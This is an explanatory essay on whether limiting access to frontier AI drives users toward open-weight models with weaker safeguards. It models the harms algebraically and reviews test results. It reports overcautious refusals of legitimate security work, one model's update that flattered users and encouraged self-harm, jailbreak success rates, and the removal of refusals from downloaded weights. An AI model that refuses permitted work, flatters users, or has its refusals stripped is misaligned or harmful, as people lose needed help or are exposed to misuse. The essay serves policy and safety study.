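# Whether restricting frontier AI access drives users toward less-safeguarded open models

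## What is the displacement argument?

The displacement argument is an objection to restricting access to the most capable AI systems. Proponents argue that when an AI company refuses requests, limits who may use a model, or delays or withdraws one, some of the people affected switch to a model with weaker safeguards. The restriction would then achieve less than the company intended, achieve nothing, or do harm.

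Suppose a security engineer finds a stranger's code on a company server and asks a commercial chatbot what it does. The chatbot refuses to answer because the code is an attack tool and the chatbot's developer does not want to help with attacks. The engineer then asks GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai lets anyone download for free, and gets an answer. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that something very similar happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Critics of restrictions add that a criminal who wanted to use the code could have switched models in the same way.

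### Models and restrictions

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Most frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, are closed. People can use a closed model only through its developer or a licensed host, which controls the computers that handle every request. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter them.

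The difference matters because some safeguards, the measures against misuse, are in the model itself and others surround it. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and the surrounding safeguards include input and output filters, account monitoring and bans. The developer of a closed model has all of these and can change them as new risks emerge, a point that Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, treats as central to the dispute. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the trained refusals but not the filters or monitoring. Users can also remove the refusals, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) pointed out about GLM-5.2. A copy altered so that it no longer refuses is called an uncensored variant.

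Restrictions come in four kinds. Refusal is the familiar one: the model, or a filter in front of it, declines a particular request.

Gating gives access only to approved users, countries or uses. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access to selected defenders, through a scheme named Project Glasswing, because it judged that the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Many gating schemes make this kind of exception, known as trusted access, and give vetted users such as security teams a version with fewer refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

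Delay is a restriction with an end date, and developers of open-weight models also use it. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Withdrawal ends existing access to a model, and the decision to restrict access isn't always the developer's own. In the main example, from June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two strongest models, and the company suspended them for everyone.

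### The premises and the conclusion

Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Some people want what the restriction withholds.
2. Another model can do the job well enough for them.
3. Having met the restriction, they move to that model.
4. The other model has weaker safeguards, and nobody watches what they do with it.
5. So the restriction does not prevent the harm it aimed at, and the oversight that came with the closed model is gone.

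Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second depends on the task and on the capability lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. A two-year-old model may write a fraudulent email as well as the newest one can, but it may be unable to find an unknown flaw in a web browser. The third premise is about behaviour, and the relevant measure is the diversion share, the fraction of restricted users who move to another model rather than give up or find a way round the restriction. The use that moves with them is called displacement.

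The argument also covers two different groups of people. If malicious users move to open models, the worry is that their attacks go ahead unseen. Ordinary users who move had no attack in mind, so restricting their access prevents no attack. They lose protection, such as a chatbot that would have responded with care to a message about suicide. Evidence that ordinary users leave is therefore not evidence that malicious users do.

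Step 5 can be read in three ways, and much of the disagreement over restrictions comes from this ambiguity. On the weak reading, displacement removes some of a restriction's benefit. On the middle reading, it removes all of the benefit, so the restriction is pointless. On the strong reading, the restriction leaves things worse than no restriction would.

The weak conclusion follows if even one malicious user switches and succeeds. The middle one requires that nearly everyone who matters switches and loses little by it, and the share required can be calculated. But the strong conclusion does not follow even if everybody switches. Suppose a lab refuses a hundred would-be attackers and all hundred get the same help from an open-weight model. The world is then no better or worse off than it would have been without the restriction. To show that the restriction made things worse, a critic has to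 identify some further harm. Perhaps the lab would have noticed a few of the hundred in its records and banned or reported them. Perhaps the refusals also stopped defenders from getting help, or drove ordinary customers, and their money, to developers who take less care. Each of these is a separate factual claim, and only the first is among the premises above.

The displacement argument resembles one that supporters of open-weight models have long made about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. They argue that if information is in a library, a model that repeats it adds little danger. The displacement argument applies the same reasoning to closed labs: if a free model already does a task, a closed model that also does it adds little danger, and refusing does little to improve safety.

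### Where a restricted user can go

A restricted user has at least seven options, although the third premise suggests only one. The options differ greatly in what happens to the safeguards.

| What the user does | What happens to the safeguards |
|---|---|
| Gives up | The restriction has worked |
| Rephrases the request | All stay in place, and the lab can see both attempts |
| Uses an older model from the same lab | Mostly stay in place, on a less capable model |
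| Uses a rival closed service | The rival's safeguards replace the lab's, and may be looser or tighter |
| Uses an open-weight model through a host | Trained refusals stay unless the host offers an uncensored variant; filters and monitoring are up to the host |
| Runs an open-weight model at home | No filters or monitoring; the user can remove the refusals |
| Circumvents the restriction | The model's refusals stay, but the lab may not know who is asking |

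A host is a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it. Circumvention means reaching the restricted model anyway, for example through a VPN, which disguises the user's country, or through a shadow API, an unauthorised service that resells access to a closed model or claims to. Not every option works against every restriction. For example, users can't get around a withdrawal by rephrasing or a refusal by using a VPN.

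Only running a model at home removes outside checks for certain, but people who make the displacement argument tend to overlook the hardware this requires. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, far more than an ordinary home computer can hold. The models that people run on their own machines are usually smaller or compressed. Anyone who wants the strongest open-weight model has to own or rent powerful hardware, or use a host that could at least monitor their use.

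So we can learn little about safety from the number of users who leave unless we also know where they go. Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that, after the June withdrawal, Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences. That would have been displacement from one closely guarded service to another.

### Who makes the argument

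Vinicius Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes an academic version of the argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), though he is responding to proposals to restrict open-weight models themselves. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of them with the specialised chips that AI needs, and the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so downloading one is among their few practical routes to a capacity of their own. Gomes argues that if restrictions close that route and nothing replaces it, people are likely to use AI through informal channels, countries are likely to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand is likely to move to providers outside Western regulation. AI use would then shift from places where some auditing is possible to places where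 there is hardly any.

Gomes's evidence that restrictions move users to open models is indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, which shows that people evade controls on hardware. He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using public AI tools against their employers' rules. Those tools may well be ordinary closed chatbots with all their safeguards on. Neither finding measures how many people leave a restricted model, or where they go. Gomes also acknowledges that running a model locally already cuts it off from the monitoring that cloud services allow. People who do that have little oversight left to lose, so his argument is weaker for them and strongest for institutions that would otherwise have stayed with a supervised service.

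Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially where capabilities are extreme, and claims only that displacement "may" offset the gain when no governed alternative exists. That puts him somewhere between the weak conclusion and the middle one. He expects that monitored cloud services and subsidised access would keep more of the activity where auditors can see it, except among people set on evading oversight. He would prefer to let weights circulate and build the checks into the chips that run them, under an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, because weights are files and can be copied as easily as the encryption software whose export the United States failed to control in the 1990s.

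The popular version of the argument is the slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", adapted from the American gun debate. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* attributes the slogan to supporters of open weights.

David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, applied the argument to refusals in July 2026. He saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", and thought that doing so only made the country less competitive. His example was a developer's claim that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would not work on. SiliconANGLE noted that this was one user's account, not a benchmark. "Without issue" could mean either that Chinese models complete the tasks or that completing them causes no harm. If a Chinese model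 completes a task, the second premise is true for that task, but this does not show that completing it for everyone who asks is harmless.

Others reach firmer conclusions about misuse. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes the middle position, calling the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". The AI researcher Andrew Ng goes further in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), written after the Hugging Face incident. He argues that guardrails hindered the defence and that open models make the world safer, though he would keep some refusals, such as those for clearly criminal acts. The law firm Mishcon de Reya attaches a condition to the strong conclusion. It argues that if the threat includes states, insiders or a lab testing a model with its refusals off, restricting the defender's tools adds almost no safety and has a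 real drawback, because such safeguards "constrain the compliant and inconvenience nobody else".

A last group of writers worries that restrictions will lead foreign customers to depend on Chinese technology. After the June withdrawal, Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Gordon that companies and governments would explore models from Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and "capable" Chinese developers. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* quotes Saif Khan, a former US Commerce Department official, who expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". Both were forecasts made soon after the withdrawal. This worry is separate from misuse, since a foreign ministry that builds on a Chinese model is not planning a cyberattack. The restriction could increase dependence on China and still have kept a dangerous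 tool from criminals.

### The defenders' short answer

People who defend restrictions mostly grant the weak conclusion. Their reply is that inconvenience and lower capability still stop many people.

Miessler (2026), in *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, observes that handguns and fentanyl are available all over the world, but shops still don't stock them next to the groceries, so that it is harder to act on an impulse. He concedes that models that will help with a murder will exist, and says only that they should not be the norm for billions of people. He also wants open models to be as good as any closed one. His argument applies most to people acting on impulse and much less to a patient criminal, who needs to find such a model only once.

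One reply to the displacement argument is that even a criminal patient enough to switch to an open model gets a less capable one. Astral Codex Ten puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones. The British government's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a Claude model from February. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), security researchers told Michigan Public that companies using closed models to find and patch flaws may therefore keep an edge over attackers using open ones.

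This kind of advantage fades, at least for any fixed level of ability. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic expected other models to catch up when it restricted access to Mythos Preview, and that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later with similar skills and weak safeguards. Anthropic is defending its own decision here, and the vulnerabilities found may not all have been fixed. Still, even if criminals can now download an equivalent model, the five months of restricted access may have been useful.

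## How much displacement would cancel the benefit of a restriction?

Under the middle and strong readings of the displacement argument, a restriction's benefit falls to zero or below zero, respectively. A few lines of algebra show what would have to be true in each case. The algebra is simplest if we start with malicious users alone and add ordinary users later.

### The benefit per malicious user

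The expected harm from the average malicious user accounts for both how likely they are to succeed and how bad the result would be. F is the expected harm if they have unrestricted use of the frontier model, after allowing for the provider's monitoring, which catches or deters some malicious users. O is the expected harm if they have to use the best alternative model, and Z is the expected harm if they have neither. Z is seldom zero, because people committed fraud and broke into computers before chatbots existed.

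Now the lab imposes a restriction. A share c of malicious users circumvent it and go on doing harm F. (People who rephrase a refused request until the model answers belong here too.) A share d divert to the alternative and do harm O. The rest, 1 − c − d, give up or go back to older tools, and do harm Z. The average harm is now

cF + dO + (1 − c − d)Z

Before the restriction it was F. The benefit per malicious user, B, is the difference between the two, which simplifies to

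B = (1 − c)(F − Z) − d(O − Z)

The first term is what the restriction's benefit would be if users had no other model to switch to. The second is how much diversion reduces that benefit.

Suppose, for illustration, that F is 10, O is 6 and Z is 2, in any unit of harm, and that one in ten malicious users circumvents the restriction. With no diversion, the benefit is 0.9 × 8, or 7.2. If six in ten divert to the alternative model, the loss is 0.6 × 4, or 2.4, leaving a benefit of 4.8. The restriction keeps two thirds of its benefit even though most malicious users have switched models. The table shows the results for different alternative models and diversion shares, with F at 10, Z at 2 and c at 0.1.

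| Harm with the alternative (O) | Share who divert (d) | Benefit per malicious user (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 0.9 (everyone who does not circumvent) | 3.6 |
| 11 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.9 (everyone who does not circumvent) | −0.9 |

Dividing the second term of the formula by the first gives the fraction of the benefit that diversion destroys:

d/(1 − c) × (O − Z)/(F − Z)

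Here d/(1 − c) is the proportion of blocked users who switch, and (O − Z)/(F − Z) is the share of the frontier model's extra harm that the alternative can cause. If the alternative is no more harmful than the frontier model, both fractions must be close to one to cancel nearly all of the restriction's benefit. Even if 95% of blocked users switch and the alternative causes 95% of the extra harm, about a tenth of the benefit remains. Estimating the remaining benefit requires both usage figures, which help estimate only the first fraction, and capability tests, which help estimate only the second.

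Restricted and open models should also be compared on how much they help with the particular harm the restriction targets. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had flagged as potentially helpful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with DeepSeek's open-weight model R1. It calls R1 "functionally similar" because R1 scored higher on aggregate benchmarks, but acknowledges that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed tests of danger. A model can be better overall and still be less help with a weapon. Similarly, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding software vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion.

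### When a restriction backfires

In the last two rows of the table, the benefit disappears because the alternative leads to more harm than the frontier model did. Under the formula's assumptions, the only other way for it to disappear is for everyone to circumvent the restriction. Because c and d are shares of the same group, d cannot exceed 1 − c. Even if everyone who fails to circumvent the restriction switches, the benefit is (1 − c)(F − O), which is positive as long as F is greater than O.

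A less capable model could lead to more harm than the frontier model because F is the harm that remains after monitoring. Suppose the frontier model would lead to 15 units of harm if nobody monitored its users, and the provider's monitoring prevents a third of that, leaving 10. A less capable open-weight model that nobody monitors could then lead to 11. In general, if monitoring prevents a fraction m of the harm, switching makes things worse when the alternative is more than 1 − m times as dangerous as an unmonitored frontier model.

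Critics of restrictions who base the strong reading on criminals moving out of the labs' sight need the labs' monitoring to work well. If monitoring prevents only 5% of the harm, switching to an open-weight model increases harm only if that model is more than 95% as dangerous as the frontier one. There are grounds to doubt that monitoring prevents much harm in cybersecurity. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that looking for vulnerabilities isn't necessarily misuse, so a provider has to tell an attacker from a security tester who asks for the same thing. They thought it unclear whether providers could do so reliably.

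The formula may overstate the restriction's benefit because it assumes that people who circumvent the restriction do no more harm than before. A lab may find it harder to identify someone who uses its model through a shadow API. If 10% of malicious users circumvent the restriction (c = 0.1) and this difficulty raises the harm each of them does from 10 to 12, the benefit falls by a further 0.2 per malicious user.

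The formula also works with averages. Suppose nine amateurs would each do 1 unit of harm with the frontier model and one professional would do 91, for an average of 10. For simplicity, assume that Z is zero and nobody circumvents the restriction. If only the professional switches to an open model, and can do just as much harm with it, the diversion share is 10%, but the restriction loses 91% of its benefit. Skilled criminals are probably more likely to switch than amateurs, so the share of users who switch will tend to understate the lost benefit.

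### Adding ordinary users

The calculation should also include ordinary users who leave. They lose whatever made them prefer the restricted model, and they may take on risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that accidental harms, such as bad health advice or help with a suicide attempt, are likely to increase as more people use a model that handles such situations badly.

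Suppose the restriction affects 100 malicious users and reduces the expected harm from each by 4.8, as in the first example, for a total reduction of 480. If 2,000 ordinary users leave because of it, the benefit is cancelled once each departure adds an average of 0.24 in expected harm. That is about a fortieth of the harm expected from one malicious user with full access. If 20,000 leave, the break-even figure falls to 0.024. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a restriction that works on malicious users can fail to reduce harm overall because ordinary users are so much more numerous.

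How much is lost when users leave depends on who they are and where they go. Other users stay and put up with the refusals, and their frustration must also be subtracted from the 480. The size of the harm the restriction prevents matters just as much. If the restriction makes a pandemic less likely, F is so large that a fortieth of it far exceeds any customer's annoyance. But if it only prevents crude jokes, losing a few customers could outweigh the benefit.

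### Time and rival developers

The formula describes a single moment, but O and d both tend to rise as other developers catch up. Commey's model includes time, although it compares keeping a dangerous model behind a hosted service with publishing its weights, which is a somewhat different choice. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries who lack the model find an adequate substitute at a constant rate, set for illustration at 0.95 a year. At that rate, the average wait is just over a year, and 39% of them still have no substitute after one year and 15% after two.

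If that rate applies to the first example and any substitute is as harmful as the frontier model, the benefit falls from 7.2 to about 2.8 after a year and about 1.1 after two. By then the restriction has prevented a good deal of harm, though it would look nearly pointless to a critic who considered only the benefit at two years.

The value of a delay also depends on what defenders do with it. In one of Commey's examples, selected defenders get the model a year before the public but need two years on average to put protection in place, while adversaries need three months to find a substitute. A defender then has an 11% chance of being ready in time.

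Commey also separates sophisticated adversaries from opportunists, who misuse a model if it is easy to get but otherwise mostly don't bother. Controlled access was the best of four policies in 18.3% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions. It was best 2.5% of the time in the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse, and 38.2% of the time in the quarter with the most. The speed at which sophisticated adversaries found substitutes made less difference. Controlled access was best 25.3% of the time where they were slowest and 12.9% where they were fastest. These percentages are not probabilities that restricting is right, and they change considerably when Commey widens or narrows the range of assumptions. Still, they suggest that much of a restriction's value could come from stopping people who would never look for a substitute.

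Neither model has a term for what rival developers gain. People who switch may bring the rival revenue and feedback, which help it build a better model and so raise O for everyone, including criminals whom the original restriction never affected. The size of this effect depends on where they switch to. Kapoor and colleagues observe that developers of open models generally don't receive the feedback and usage logs that closed developers do. Someone who runs downloaded weights at home pays the developer nothing and gives it very little information, while a subscriber to the developer's hosted service may provide both revenue and feedback.

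### Marginal risk

This way of counting comes from the debate over open-weight models and the idea of marginal risk. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues turned that idea into a method for assessing deliberate misuse.

Kapoor and colleagues' framework for assessing the risk added by open models has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes how much of that risk exists without open models and what defences are already in place. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six.

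They also applied the framework to two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds vulnerabilities automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because people could tune an open model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop. They based the first judgment on the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Models like GLM-5.3 have since changed the facts, but analysts can still use the framework.

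In the same terms, B is the marginal risk, per malicious user, of offering the frontier model without the restriction. Any marginal risk figure depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, a world without modern AI systems, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers don't consistently specify which they use. In the first example, the frontier model's marginal risk is 10 − 2 = 8 against the pre-AI baseline and 10 − 6 = 4 against the post-AI baseline. The formula gives 4.8, which is between the two. Comparing a model only with the best alternative assumes that every blocked user finds and uses that alternative.

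Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions. It doesn't cover the tradeoff between benefits and risks, the downsides of withholding a model, or unforeseen threats. It also doesn't get companies to coordinate, and that gap matters most when a company uses marginal risk to excuse its own release.

### "Someone else will supply it anyway"

If users can get the same help from a rival's model, a lab may conclude that restricting its own achieves nothing. Several labs' safety policies already allow for this reasoning. It has some merit, because safeguards cost money and annoy customers, and a company may reasonably question spending money on ones that make nobody safer.

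According to Williams and colleagues, misuse stays the same when a lab lowers its safeguards to a rival's level only if bad actors know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two models together. They doubt all three conditions. A terrorist may try the most famous model rather than the least guarded one, moving from a closed model to an open one can take effort, and two models with different strengths may do more damage in combination. Even if all three conditions hold, they apply only to misuse. A lab that drops its protections for users in distress exposes its own customers to harm, even if a rival has already exposed other people.

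The reasoning fails when every supplier relies on it. Suppose two labs have equally dangerous models and users can switch freely between them. Expected harm per malicious user is 2 if both labs restrict access and 10 if one or both supply their models. Once both have supplied them, each lab can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero because the other's model is available, but together they have raised expected harm by 8 per malicious user.

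Courts have faced this problem outside AI. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five owners liable.

A reader's comment on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how each additional developer adds less risk as the number of developers grows. In its example, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and only a 10% chance of having made it safe by then, and the first such AI built determines the outcome. The chance of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three. The third developer can claim to have added less than three percentage points, though by the same arithmetic it would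 pose a 72% risk if it were the only developer. The commenter was correcting the post's rougher estimate of each developer's share, but agreed with its complaint that such calculations ignore the possibility of coordination.

The same thing can happen gradually. If each lab may release a model that does 1 unit more harm than the most dangerous one already available, eight releases can raise the total from 2 to 10 without breaking the rule. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that small increases can compound in this way even when each release looks acceptable.

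*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, uses marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of models already available. It recommends lighter checks for open releases well below the closed frontier, although it acknowledges that small increases in risk add up. Closed labs can meanwhile point to open-weight models when they consider loosening their own safeguards. Each side's releases then become part of the other's baseline. Comparing models this way doesn't limit total risk, so a limit would have to be set separately, for example as a fixed ceiling on overall risk.

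The argument that someone else will supply the model anyway is strongest when someone already has. If equally dangerous weights are on the internet, nobody can recall them, and a lab that refuses the same task will stop mainly people who don't know about the alternative or won't make the effort to use it. If the alternative is a closed model, its developer can still tighten the safeguards or withdraw it. If the alternative doesn't exist yet, the argument rests on a forecast. A lab that acts on that forecast makes it more likely to come true, because the next lab can use the release to justify its own. In the two-lab example, whichever lab moves first adds the full 8 units of harm, whatever it expected the other to do.

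## How much weaker are the safeguards on open-weight models?

A closed model has several layers of safeguards, so one may work where another fails. The table shows what happens to each layer when a user downloads an open-weight model and when a company hosts it for customers.

| Layer | Downloaded weights | Commercial host |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present, but the user can remove them | Present, unless the host serves an altered copy |
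| Filters on inputs and outputs | Absent, unless the user chooses to run them | The host decides |
| Account monitoring | None | The host can monitor, but the developer usually can't |
| Identity checks | None once copies circulate | The host decides |
| Bans | No effect | The host can ban a user, who can go to another host |
| Patching or withdrawal | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies still work | The host can replace or drop the model, but other hosts may keep it |

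Developers can publish filters alongside a model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs the model can easily switch them off. Developers also can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, which Casper and colleagues illustrate by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because it doesn't control the copies.

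A company that hosts an open-weight model can restore most of the safeguards lost when the model is downloaded, such as filtering and monitoring. Most people who use the largest open-weight models probably use a host, since few own the necessary hardware, and they usually get the model unmodified. The safeguards they encounter may therefore not be much weaker than a closed model's. Anzen Research, a little-known auditor, found that some of the refusals it measured in Kimi K3 reflected the provider's behaviour as well as the model's. But some hosts neither filter nor monitor, and an attacker can choose one of them.

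### How well do trained refusals hold?

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported on tests of three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the testers used a common jailbreak, which is wording meant to get round a model's refusals, the most secure of the three, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models. When working as an agent that carries out tasks with software tools, R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task. One of the four US models tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so openness alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

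The results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in 10 longer tasks that involved building an attack on a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser. Those tasks weren't openly framed as malicious, so the model may not refuse an attacker who doesn't state a bad purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

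CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added filters, and tested the US models with their public safeguards. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, takes the same approach to simulate a motivated attacker. This is the right comparison for someone who can run the model privately, but it probably overstates the gap for an ordinary customer of a host that adds filters.

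Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before its developer was due to publish the weights. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws) or carry out offensive cyber operations.

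A high refusal rate on direct requests can also overstate the strength of a model's safeguards. In *Security Stress Test*, the research organisation FAR.AI reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism, but that attackers with little skill got past its refusals almost every time. One successful jailbreak had been public since the previous model, and DeepSeek had not fixed the weakness.

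More recent tests show that open-weight models differ widely in how often they comply with dangerous requests. In December 2026 the evaluation company Arena published a ranking of 15 open-weight models, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 described in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, and ran each request five times per model in an environment cut off from the internet. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, and 44.2% for M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax.

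Models complied with more requests when asked repeatedly. In five attempts, the average model complied at least once with 28.8% of the requests, and M3.1 Flash with 68.3%. Arena had not yet tested closed models, so its ranking can't show how much weaker the safeguards on open models are.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers both open-weight and closed models. It estimates that a single jailbreak attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Gemini 4 Neon, both closed models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst, but the tracker also covers how agents behave on ordinary tasks, so that result may not reflect resistance to jailbreaks alone.

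### What happens when users remove the refusals?

All these tests measure models with their refusals intact. Users can cheaply remove refusals from open-weight models, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* concludes that this is probably true of every such model. CAISI therefore treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured the effect of removing safeguards from ten models in two families, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They asked each model more than 1,100 dangerous questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and recorded how often it answered. They tested its relevant knowledge separately, with nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects.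 Then they removed the models' refusals and repeated both tests.

The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, and the altered ones answered up to 95%. Altering the models hardly changed their knowledge. On the biology part of the test, the smallest Llama model got about 55% of the answers right and the largest about 85%, both before and after the change. So the original training had taught the models to refuse dangerous questions without removing the knowledge needed to answer them.

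Dombrowski and colleagues estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying the share of dangerous questions it answers by its score on the knowledge test. A model that answered 95% of the questions and scored 85% on the test would have an estimate of about 0.81. Most of the original models had estimates below 0.05 whatever their size, but the altered models' estimates rose with size. The safety gap, the difference between the estimates for the original and altered versions, was therefore widest for the largest models. A developer that tests only the original version may conclude that a bigger model is no more dangerous than a small one.

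The score is a rough proxy and may overstate the danger, because a model that does well on harmless multiple-choice questions may be worse at giving usable instructions for a weapon. The models are also old by 2026 standards, and Dombrowski and colleagues did not test any that developers had trained to resist tampering.

Most users don't need to remove safeguards themselves, because other people share modified models. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the Hugging Face site for language models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened their safeguards. He found a growing number of them, in 8,608 repositories. More than half used a file format suited to consumer hardware. In tests of a selection, unmodified models complied with 18.8% of unsafe requests and modified ones with an average of 74.1%. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters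 complied as often as ones with 70 billion. Casper and colleagues also describe thousands of text models tuned to disable safeguards.

These counts don't tell us how many people use uncensored variants, or how many use them for crime. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", so many of the models may be for fiction or sexual chat. Hugging Face counts downloads, not users, and one person may download the same model several times. Its counts also leave out people who use a model through a host that has already downloaded it. The counts do show that the top 5% of providers account for over 60% of downloads.

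### Closed models fail too

Some closed models have weak safeguards, and even strong ones don't stop everyone. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) used developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Skilled attackers given ten attempts could get past the safeguards about half the time. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested how much it would cost to jailbreak four leading closed models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). An attacker who leaves Claude may therefore gain little by choosing an open model over Grok.

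Some open-weight models refuse more than some closed ones. *RefusalBench*, which gave 19 models the same biology prompts in May 2026, found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%, and the developer's country did not predict the rate. In appliedscientific's *RefusalBench* results table, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 refuses more than 90% of prompts. The closed GPT-5.4 Mini refuses between 4% and 42%, depending on the type of prompt, and Amazon's closed Nova Pro refuses almost none.

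But Kimi K2.6 refused dangerous prompts only nine percentage points more often than harmless ones. Some of its refusals may also have come from a host's filters rather than the model's weights. When CAISI tested Kimi K2.6 and other Chinese models without added filters, they answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models did. CAISI's questions differed from those in *RefusalBench*, but a host's filters could also explain part of the discrepancy between the two results. *RefusalBench* itself attributes Anthropic's high refusal rate more to the service through which people reach its models than to the weights.

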